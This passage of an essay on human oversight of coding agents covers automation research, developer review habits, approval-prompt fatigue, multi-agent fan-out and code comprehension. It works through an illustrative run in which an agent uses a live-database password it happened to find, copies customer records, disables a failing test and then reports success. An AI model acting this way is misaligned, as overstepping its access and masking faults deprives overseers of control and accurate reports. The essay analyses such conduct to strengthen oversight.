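Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant had failed while the procedure system meant to help the operators kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when such a system itself stops working or gives wrong advice. A working system may well help people deal with a broken valve, and more help may be better.

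They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Each counterbalanced condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. These objections are good, but another is weaker. Wickens and colleagues wanted more weight given to the operators' own ratings, which did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation, but self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know.

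Laboratory tasks support the trade-off fairly well, but it remains unproven for experts at work, as Wickens and colleagues accept. The lumberjack model describes problems caused by the automation itself, rather than problems with other causes. It therefore applies to a developer reviewing the payment run, because the agent's own mistakes are the most likely source of trouble.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

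None of these experiments involved a language model, and ten-minute trials are much shorter than a three-hour run. Practitioners have begun to apply Bainbridge's paper to agents, as in the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, but they rely on argument rather than experiment. How well the older findings transfer to agents depends on the mechanism.

Time pressure is the clearest difference. Bainbridge noted that some processes can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but others, such as a pressurised water nuclear reactor, can fail within seconds. Most agent runs can wait, because the developer can stop the agent and come back to it later. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured would therefore matter little for most agent runs. For the payment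 service, a better measure of harm is whether the developer accepts the faulty change.

But stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as copying the customer records. It may also be awkward to leave a database move half-finished. And a developer needs something to prompt them to press the stop button.

Developers also have the advantage of a written record. A developer can go back to minute 70 and read the command, whereas a plant operator who missed an hour may never recover the reasoning behind a controller's actions. An overseer who has lost track of an agent can therefore catch up later by reading, but this can take a long time. At 20 seconds for each of the 340 tool calls, reading the payment trace would take almost two hours, and 20 seconds isn't long enough to understand a failed repair to the refund code. The agent also produces the record without any effort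 from the developer, so it is even less likely to keep them informed than the logs that Bainbridge's operators filled in by hand.

She wrote that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Coding agents' methods are surprisingly easy to follow, because the agents use ordinary commands and write ordinary code that a developer can read. But they often work faster than anyone can read.

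Declining vigilance probably matters less than its prominence in the older literature suggests. Most runs end well within half an hour, and on a three-hour run the developer usually isn't watching. An agent's trace is also full of events, nearly all of them harmless, unlike a dial on which little happens. Finding the one connection to the live database among 340 tool calls is still a search for a rare signal, but the person searching can choose when to start and take breaks.

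The shift from active to passive processing seems likely to carry over more directly. In Kaber and Endsley's terms, the payment developer handed over generating, selecting and implementing, and also stopped monitoring for the afternoon. The participants in the navigation study at least saw each decision as the system made it. The developer never weighed one way of preventing double refunds against another, so there is no reason to expect them to understand why the old database mattered. The box experiment gives some reason for optimism, because handing over fast, detailed work can free people to think about the whole. The developer turned to other work, but could have spent those three hours checking which other systems read the old database.

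Complacency may be worse with agents because feedback arrives late. Operators of a badly controlled plant often see the problem within the hour. A bug in an agent's code may not cause a duplicate refund until weeks after the release, and the refund may then look like a customer's mistake. In the meantime, the developer counts the run as a success and has one more reason to skip the next trace.

Agents can also hide symptoms, much as the autopilot did. When a command fails, a coding agent tries something else, and the diff at the end shows only the version that worked. Disabling the refund test went further, because it removed the signal that something was wrong. In a plant, engineers can plot the course a temperature should follow and set an alarm for departures from it. Nobody can plot a database move in advance, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. A company can set an alarm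 for connections to the live database if someone thinks of it, but no simple rule would catch the mistaken judgement that a test was merely unreliable.

Finally, the operators in the older studies read instruments that were usually separate from the controller they were checking, so a faulty thermometer and a faulty controller would rarely produce the same error. An agent's final report comes from the same model that did the work, so it is likely to repeat any misjudgement the model made earlier, as it did with the refund test.

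## What do developers look at while a coding agent works, and what do they skip?

Developers who use coding agents mostly check the plan at the start of a run and the result at the end, and they skip much of what happens in between. The evidence comes from interviews, screen recordings, a survey and usage logs, and nearly all of it concerns runs that lasted seconds or minutes.

### Before, during and after a run

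For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after a run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What the developers did |
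|---|---|
| A priori control, before giving the agent a task | Forbade certain actions, such as deleting particular files; kept a file of standing instructions about the project |
| Co-planning, before the agent starts on the task | Drafted a plan with the agent; split the task into small pieces; wrote the crucial bit of code themselves |
| Real-time monitoring, during the run | Watched the log or the agent's reasoning; paused or stopped the agent |
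| Post hoc review, after the run | Read the diff; ran tests; tried out the program; asked a model to check the result |

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who opened the log only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had learned to expect that after half an hour or an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Even when developers caught a mistake midway, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

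Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants could skip monitoring because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards. Splitting up work has another advantage, since Kumar and colleagues found that developers who solved an issue step by step succeeded more often than those who handed it over whole. But because the tasks were small, Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews provide little evidence about a three-hour run. Twelve of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools.

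In a much smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use an agent to write a script that copies data between Excel files. Three of them read the agent's plan attentively. Once the agent began to write and run code, two looked away from the laptop to other parts of the room, and a third engineer said, "I'm not reading all of that." Most accepted the work when the right Excel file appeared. This was a formative study with four people and one short task, so it is useful for suggesting what to test in a larger one.

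A survey from a year after the interviews seems to contradict them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026, keeping 203 responses and discarding 380 that were incomplete, hurried or otherwise suspect. They found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed in a year, but the wording of the answer probably matters more. Both someone who follows every command and someone who glances at the window between emails could truthfully choose it. Only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did. In the payment run, the connection to the live database appeared only in the trace, so most of these developers would have missed it unless they noticed it as it happened.

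*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of runs. After about 46% of runs, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in their next message. They objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was working.

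Developers may have been watching even when they didn't interrupt, because the median run took about 20 seconds, which left little time to step in. Only one run in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The agent also gave them few reasons to check on it, since it stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of runs. The high rate of pushback shows that many of them examined the result closely enough to find fault with it.

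### Four shortcuts for checking the result

Reviewing a finished run can itself be superficial. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that their participants used to get through it.

Some developers who had helped write a detailed plan would check the plan and assume that the agent had followed it. "I just look at the plan," said one, who saw no need to know what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but a plan can't include decisions that the agent makes later. The payment developer could have approved an excellent plan at 2 p.m., but it wouldn't have mentioned the password that the agent found at minute 70.

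Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and a failure shows the developer where to look. Several participants said this works only if the tests are good, and one argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured every requirement. Reliance on tests may be less common than the interviews suggest. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents mentioned automated tests when asked how they reviewed agents' code, while 56% said they inspected diffs and 63% said they compared the output with the requirements.

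A third habit was skimming. One developer read only the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. A second developer spot-checked whether the agent had missed important files. For large changes, the second developer also had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, to check whether the main parts were there and properly connected. This leaves part of the checking to the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers also delegated understanding and validating code to the agent.

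Finally, developers trusted the agent most readily where they knew least. One said that when an agent used an unfamiliar library, there was usually no choice but to believe it. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The amount someone reads can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight, because a reader without the relevant knowledge can go through the whole diff and still be unable to spot mistakes. One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer if they agreed, but this helps only to the extent that the two don't make the same mistakes.

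Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, though that leaves open when they are good enough. Not everyone used them all the time. One participant approved every line of software that coworkers depended on, because people in meetings would ask exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Checking the program instead of the code

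Unlike interviews and surveys, screen recordings don't depend on what people remember doing. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the screens of 11 students during 22 sessions of 20 minutes each. Each student had one session with GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions and proposes changes for the user to apply, and one with Cursor's agent, which edits the files itself. In one session they worked on their own project, and in the other they added a form to an unfamiliar web application. The researchers randomly assigned which tool each student used for which project.

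The researchers divided the recordings into cycles, each covering everything a student checked between writing one prompt and the next.

| What the students did | With the chat assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, unfamiliar application | 62% of cycles | 34% of cycles |
| Read code, own project | 73% of cycles | 29% of cycles |
| Viewed the running app | 47% of cycles | 83% of cycles |
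| After reading the AI's output, went to the code | 76% of moves | 32% of moves |
| After reading the AI's output, went to the app | 8% of moves | 50% of moves |

The students' most common cycle with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the running app, skipping both the code and the agent's account of its changes. Their prompts to the agent also focused less on the code. They told it what the app should do, whereas they asked the chat assistant how the code worked or where to put something.

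The drop in code reading was statistically significant even with so few people, but the tools explain part of it. Students using the chat assistant had to open the files to make the edits, and the researchers counted moving around in files as reading code. The tasks also favoured testing in the app, because the students were adding features they could see working on the screen. Opening a form and pressing "save" is a sensible way to test it, but a similar check would be a poor test of the payment service, where the fault appears only when two refund requests arrive at the same moment.

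Schutz and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They concluded that working with the agent left students indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects, and did not lighten their mental load. Their measure of interest was the difference in one type of brain wave, called alpha, between the right and left sides of the forehead:

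asymmetry = ln(alpha power, right) − ln(alpha power, left)

Alpha waves weaken where the brain is more active, so a positive value means more activity on the left, which researchers associate with wanting to engage with something. On students' own projects, the median was −0.04 with the agent and 0.38 with the chat assistant. Mental load, estimated from two other signals, was also higher with the agent, at 0.94 against 0.67, where 0 is the level at rest.

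These results call for considerable caution. Five students used the agent on their own project, and the headset recorded no usable signal for two of them. The claim that people lose interest even in their own software therefore comes from comparing the other three with six different students. The headset used dry electrodes, which give a noisier signal than the gel electrodes used in laboratories, and its front pair sat next to the usual positions for this measure. For these reasons, Schutz and colleagues described the EEG results without testing them statistically. A value near zero is also weak evidence of indifference, because it shows only that the two sides of the brain were about equally active.

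The result on mental load is compatible with what developers report. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest.

Usage data suggest that people outside the laboratory are also reading less code, though these data are harder to interpret. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code (save a set of changes to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% within a month. The newsletter describes these users as no longer checking the code. Some surely don't, but developers can also read changes after the agent commits them, and many teams review changes before release. Baumann and colleagues found that 65% of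 the agent's code ended up in commits in sessions where it wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 56% where people wrote some of it themselves. They point out that either the agent's code was better in the first group of sessions or the users looked at it less carefully.

### What happens to approval prompts

An approval prompt is hard to ignore because the agent waits for an answer, but people can answer it without reading it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

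Such a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second agent reviews the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent refused seven of them. If it judged correctly, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99% of the 720.

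To test whether people read approval prompts, a research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

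The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall result, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly. But the testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, so even if developers at work refused several times as many, they would still miss many.

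Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in developers' accounts of their own habits. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a larger one. Developers who inspected diffs did approve some risky actions less often, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

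Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and tire of more prompts.

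Many developers avoid permission prompts. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything it can write a script for. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that as Claude Code users gain experience, they turn off approvals more often but also interrupt more. The same research found that 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

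Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue and introduced "auto mode" to address it. A separate model checks each action that could do real damage and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the main individual and team plans, so these users no longer see a prompt before every action unless they choose to.

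In the planted-command test, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers had refused, so adding their judgement to the model's would have stopped only six more. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode let 17% through, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

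These tests measure how many dangerous actions go ahead, and a system can reduce that number without the overseer learning anything. A prompt about the live payment database would have given the developer a chance to find out at minute 70 what the agent was doing. Auto mode might well have blocked the connection, since it is meant to catch behaviour such as using a password the agent found by chance. If it had let the connection through, the developer would have seen no prompt at all. People who were already clicking "approve" without looking lose little awareness by switching to auto mode.

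Developers seem to pay more attention to questions about the plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes, but people have to read a plan to know what they want changed. Attention to the plan also fits how users and the agent divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

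### How long would it take to read everything?

The time it takes to review a change is

time = lines changed ÷ lines reviewed per hour

Suppose a careful reviewer covers 400 lines an hour, or nine seconds a line. Repetitive code takes less time and a subtle change to the refund logic takes much more, so the table also gives times for half and double that speed.

| Change to review | Lines | At 200 an hour | At 400 an hour | At 800 an hour |
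|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical commit by Claude Code | 80 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three hours of work by an agent | 1,680 | 8.4 hours | 4.2 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Average commit by Claude Code | 4,650 | 23 hours | 12 hours | 5.8 hours |

*Agentic Much?* (2026) examines 790 commits that Claude Code made to projects on GitHub. The median commit added 70 lines and deleted 9, while the means were 3,743 and 909. The largest commit added 1.6 million lines, enough to account for more than half of the mean for added lines. Nobody would read a commit of that size line by line, and much of it was probably data or generated files.

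The figure for three hours of work is a rough projection from much shorter runs. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, Baumann and colleagues found a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, or about 560 lines an hour. A reviewer keeping pace would have to read a line every 6.4 seconds. Someone following the work live would have to read a line roughly every four seconds, because about a third of what the agent writes never reaches a commit.

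The code is only part of the output. Anthropic found that a prompt leads to about ten actions and 2,400 words of text on average. Reading that much text at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, but the median run lasts less than one.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again, since the agent might have changed other parts. If they do so after each of two corrections, a 4.2-hour review grows to 12.6 hours. Pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for others to review, are also getting larger. Cursor reports that the median size among its users has more than doubled since January 2026. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents.

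However, lack of time can't explain all the skipping, because a typical commit takes only 12 minutes to read. The students in the EEG study had small changes to check but still read the code in only about a third of cycles. Another reason, according to several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, is that code they haven't written is harder to understand. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting.

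For the payment run, the time needed to read the diff and the trace would alone discourage most people. If the diff were 1,680 lines long, it would take just over four hours to read, and the trace would take almost two more. The developer would spend twice as long reading as the agent spent working, and would still find no mention of the finance team's nightly job.

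## What is lost when the overseer steps away or runs several agents at once?

Besides reading what the agent did, a developer who comes back to the payment run at five o'clock has to recall what they wanted at two, work out what state the service is in now, and decide on the next step. Psychologists have studied how people do this when they return to their own half-finished work. It is harder for an overseer because the agent kept working while they were away, and harder still if several other agents were running too.

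### Picking up a suspended goal

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that goals are ordinary memories that fade with time, and that the most active goal at any moment directs what a person does. Their model has no special store for unfinished intentions. Earlier theories often assumed one, a "stack" that returns the previous goal as soon as a person completes the current one.

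Old goals fade gradually, so a new goal has to become stronger than the ones still in memory. Strengthening it takes time, and the stronger it gets, the more it interferes after the person moves on to something else. Newer goals also make it harder to recall a goal that the person has set aside. To recall it, they need a cue that is present both when they suspend the goal, so that the two become linked, and when they return. Altmann and Trafton tested this model against solution times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people must constantly put off one move until they have made others.

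At two o'clock the payment developer was looking at the old database code and thinking about keeping the service's behaviour unchanged. At five they were looking at a diff and a final report, and much of what might have reminded them of that aim was no longer on the screen. Hodgetts and Jones tested people on a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that they resumed faster if they'd had a moment to prepare before the interruption, but were slower and had more trouble retrieving the goal if the visual cues had changed afterwards. A coding agent's normal work changes much of what the developer was looking at.

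The length of the absence matters too. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. They only measured interruptions of up to one minute, so their results support the mechanism but can't tell us how long resuming would take after a three-hour absence.

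### How long programmers take to get going again

Studies of programmers at work come closer to the right timescale. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, collected in 2005. A new session began after at least 15 minutes of inactivity in the code editor. Programmers made their first change to the code within a minute of starting in only 10% of the sessions with any editing, and took over half an hour in about 30%.

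For 12 of the programmers, all at one company, the recordings also showed where they went first. In 83% of sessions, they began editing somewhere other than the method (a named block of code) they had last worked on. On average, they visited seven places in the code before changing anything. When they continued in the same method, they started editing within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% when they had looked elsewhere first. This fits the idea that people resume quickly when they have a good cue.

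These delays are upper limits on how long the programmers took to recover from an interruption, as Parnin and Rugaber point out. Some of the programmers were probably starting a new task, and some of the longest delays may have been spent debugging. The overseer of an agent lacks the best cue these programmers had, which was their own last edit in the file. The overseer also depends more on the record of changes, which the programmers consulted before their first edit in only about 4% of sessions.

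Programmers have long made their own cues. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. If the payment developer had written "refunds must still go out only once" before leaving, the note would have been there both when they put the goal aside and when they came back. An agent's summary may cover the state of the work in detail, but it can't fully replace such a note, because the developer first sees it on their return and it has no link to what they were thinking at two o'clock. Agents can still help developers catch up on the state of the work, even after very long absences. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used them to catch up on code changes after paternity leave.

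### Why changes on the screen go unnoticed

When people see something change, the movement usually catches their eye. If something hides the moment of change, they have to compare what they see now with what they remember, and they rarely remember much detail. Psychologists call the resulting failure to notice the change "change blindness". In one demonstration, two versions of a photograph alternate with a brief blank between them. Viewers can search for many seconds before they notice that a large object keeps appearing and disappearing, even though they know something is changing.

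A developer who steps away for three hours doesn't see the agent make any of its changes. At five o'clock the test results show 411 passes, which looks fine unless the developer remembers that there used to be 412. The test database is full of payment records, which is normal for a payment service. The developer would have to remember the earlier state of both to notice that anything had changed.

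A diff makes the comparison for the overseer, but only for the files it covers. Other displays that help people catch up also mark what is different, so the overseer doesn't have to remember. The demonstrations of change blindness use pictures and gaps of a fraction of a second, so applying them to test counts and databases is an inference. It seems fairly safe, since a developer has to remember far more than the viewer of a photograph, and for much longer.

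### How many agents can one person handle?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of robots that one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. It was first meant for robots on the ground, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to unmanned aircraft:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

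Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. While one robot runs unattended, the operator has time to attend to (neglect time ÷ interaction time) others, so the operator can manage (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 robots in total.

Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends 4 minutes reading and answering its question. The developer can handle 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents, returning to each one every 24 minutes, but has no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit gives the developer about 17 minutes of work in every 24, which is enough for four agents.

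The formula also assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time consists of queueing, when a vehicle needs help while the operator is busy with another, and time lost to poor situation awareness, when the operator doesn't realise a vehicle needs help. People also need time to rebuild their understanding of a problem after switching to it, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time, not waiting time.

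If the developer needs 3 minutes to reorient before each 4-minute exchange, interaction time rises to 7 minutes. If each agent also waits 3 minutes in the queue, the developer can manage 20 ÷ (7 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents, half the original number. Even this assumes that the developer notices every agent that needs attention.

In the payment run, the agent needed a person at minute 70, when it found the live password, but nobody looked until minute 180. With 10 minutes for each check, the simple formula gives 70 ÷ 10 + 1 = 8 runs like this at a time. Adding the 110 unnoticed minutes to the time for each check reduces that to 70 ÷ (10 + 110) + 1 = 1.6, or one run in practice. The natural way to measure neglect time is to count until the agent stops, which would have given 180 ÷ 10 + 1 = 19 runs.

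### Testing the formula with drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine of the 12 had piloting experience. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, a quieter one with seven events that required a new plan and a busier one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people assigned to each. The simplest display was a table of times and targets, and the most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

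| Why the drone was waiting | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator hadn't noticed that it needed attention | 264 seconds |

Problems that people hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. People left drones circling over targets because they had forgotten to fire, or let them fly into danger. In the busier sessions, including the waiting time lowered the number of drones each person was predicted to handle by 36% with the most automated display and by as much as 67% with the others.

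One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate help. People who run several agents may recognize this problem.

With three people per display, none of these percentages is precise. The researchers also inferred poor awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who was thinking hard or deliberately waiting would have produced the same data.

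The formula needs some care with coding agents too, because it assumes that the agents are alike and independent, and two agents editing the same file are not independent. Queues also get shorter with fewer agents, so a developer who cut back would have to remeasure the 3 minutes of queueing in the example. More importantly, a waiting drone may be shot down, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually loses only time, so a developer who doesn't mind idle agents can run more of them than the formula allows. The unnoticed minutes can do more harm, because an agent that has made a mistake keeps building on it.

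### What developers report about parallel agents

The formula does not support running agents in parallel for most runs. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said a typical run on production software took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Prototypes and heavy users' tasks took 15 to 25 minutes. With one minute of neglect and four of interaction, fan-out is 1.25, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

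Developers still run several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft with plenty of experience of parallel agents. Running three at a time was most common. Nobody had run more than eight on their own machine, though one person had also sent small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The interviewees estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several agents and 49% with one.

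They had mostly started running several agents to fill the time spent waiting for one. One who ran five or six said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Another concentrated on one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in an earlier one. Altmann and Trafton's model would predict this for someone with several similar goals and a row of terminal windows that look alike.

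The overseers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which are also the events that most urgently need a person. They would return to a session and find it stuck. Ten of the 14 kept every agent visible at a glance, but they often missed an update when they looked away even briefly.

Long and colleagues then surveyed 16 other developers at the company, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel:

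| What they had trouble with | Developers (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the agents' decisions | 15 |
| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 |
| The mental effort of switching between sessions | 14 |
| Missing changes in an agent's status | 11 |
| Recalling what had already been done | 11 |
| Knowing when to intervene | 10 |

All of this is self-reported, and the team that collected it was building a tool for these very problems. The same 16 people later did coding tasks in 20-minute blocks, which the researchers logged. The number of agents they ran at once peaked at an average of 2.3 with ordinary tools and 3.3 with the team's dashboard, though they felt no more in control with the dashboard. The study relied on self-ratings, which have the same weakness as SART, to measure how often people switched between agents and how aware they were of what the agents were doing.

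Evidence on longer parallel runs is even thinner. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who works on three to eight projects at once and saves big tasks for times when they are distracted. While writing the quoted text, the developer had agents reorganising the code of four projects, a one- to two-hour job for each project.

In 90 minutes an agent writes about 840 lines that end up in the project. At the reading speeds from the previous section, a careful reviewer needs about 126 minutes to read them. Fan-out is then 90 ÷ 126 + 1 = 1.7, so someone who reads everything can supervise one such agent. Someone who runs four must be checking them in some quicker way or leaving some unchecked.

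Some developers have other agents do part of the monitoring. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had agents look for any agent that was "hung or stuck in place" and help it along. This should shorten the wait when an agent stalls, but it would not have helped with the payment run, where the agent was never stuck.

Parallel work is also growing at OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that more of its researchers had four or more agents running at once at their daily peak. The count includes agents that other agents had started, so a researcher may not have known about all of them. Use varied widely in mid-August, when the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at list prices and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

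### How often people still have to step in

OpenAI has also published figures on how often its researchers intervene. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. The October figures mentioned earlier were well above those for March, which EconoTimes also reports:

| Estimated time for a person to do the task | Done without intervention, March 2026 | Done without intervention, October 2026 |
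|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figure covers only successes, while the later percentages are shares of all the tasks. The other 65% of the longest tasks in October therefore include both failures and tasks that succeeded with a person's help.

The hours are estimates of human effort, though Fortune (2026) misreported them as the agents' own time. These figures are therefore only indirect evidence of what happens when someone leaves an agent alone for an afternoon.

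They do show why it's risky to start several large tasks and walk away. If each of four tasks in the longest band has a 35% chance of finishing without help, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four will do so is only 1.5% (0.35⁴). For four tasks in the shorter band, it is 4.5%. Almost every time, at least one agent will need help or fail, and the overseer has to find out which agents did.

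As with the interruptions in Claude Code, an intervention doesn't show how much the person knew, and the absence of one is even harder to interpret. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, but a task can succeed even if the agent does something its overseer would have stopped. The payment run could easily count as a success without intervention, because the agent finished the move, 411 tests passed and the developer never stepped in.

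## How much less do people know about code an agent wrote for them?

A run can succeed without its overseer learning anything, so researchers have to test people on the code an agent wrote for them. The most direct test so far is *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues. Students who had used an agent averaged about 0.67 out of 1 on questions about their own program, compared with 0.84 for students who had to write most of the code themselves. The gap varied widely with the kind of question.

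### Questions about one's own program

The 54 computer-science students came from two US colleges and had more than five years of coding experience on average. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a tic-tac-toe variant in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5×5 board. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is now well out of date.

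One assistant was an agent that edited the student's files, showed the edits as diffs the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and helped only with syntax, in generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write the program or adapt the snippets by hand. The experiment therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing it oneself, not with using an ordinary chat assistant that will write a whole program on request.

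The students then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions that GPT-5.2 had tailored to their code. During the quiz, they could see only the short extracts of code in the questions.

| What the questions asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
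| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The largest gap was in recognising code snippets, where agent users scored 0.19 and chatbot users scored 0.92 after correction for guessing. The averages were 1.87 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), and researchers usually call 0.8 a large difference.

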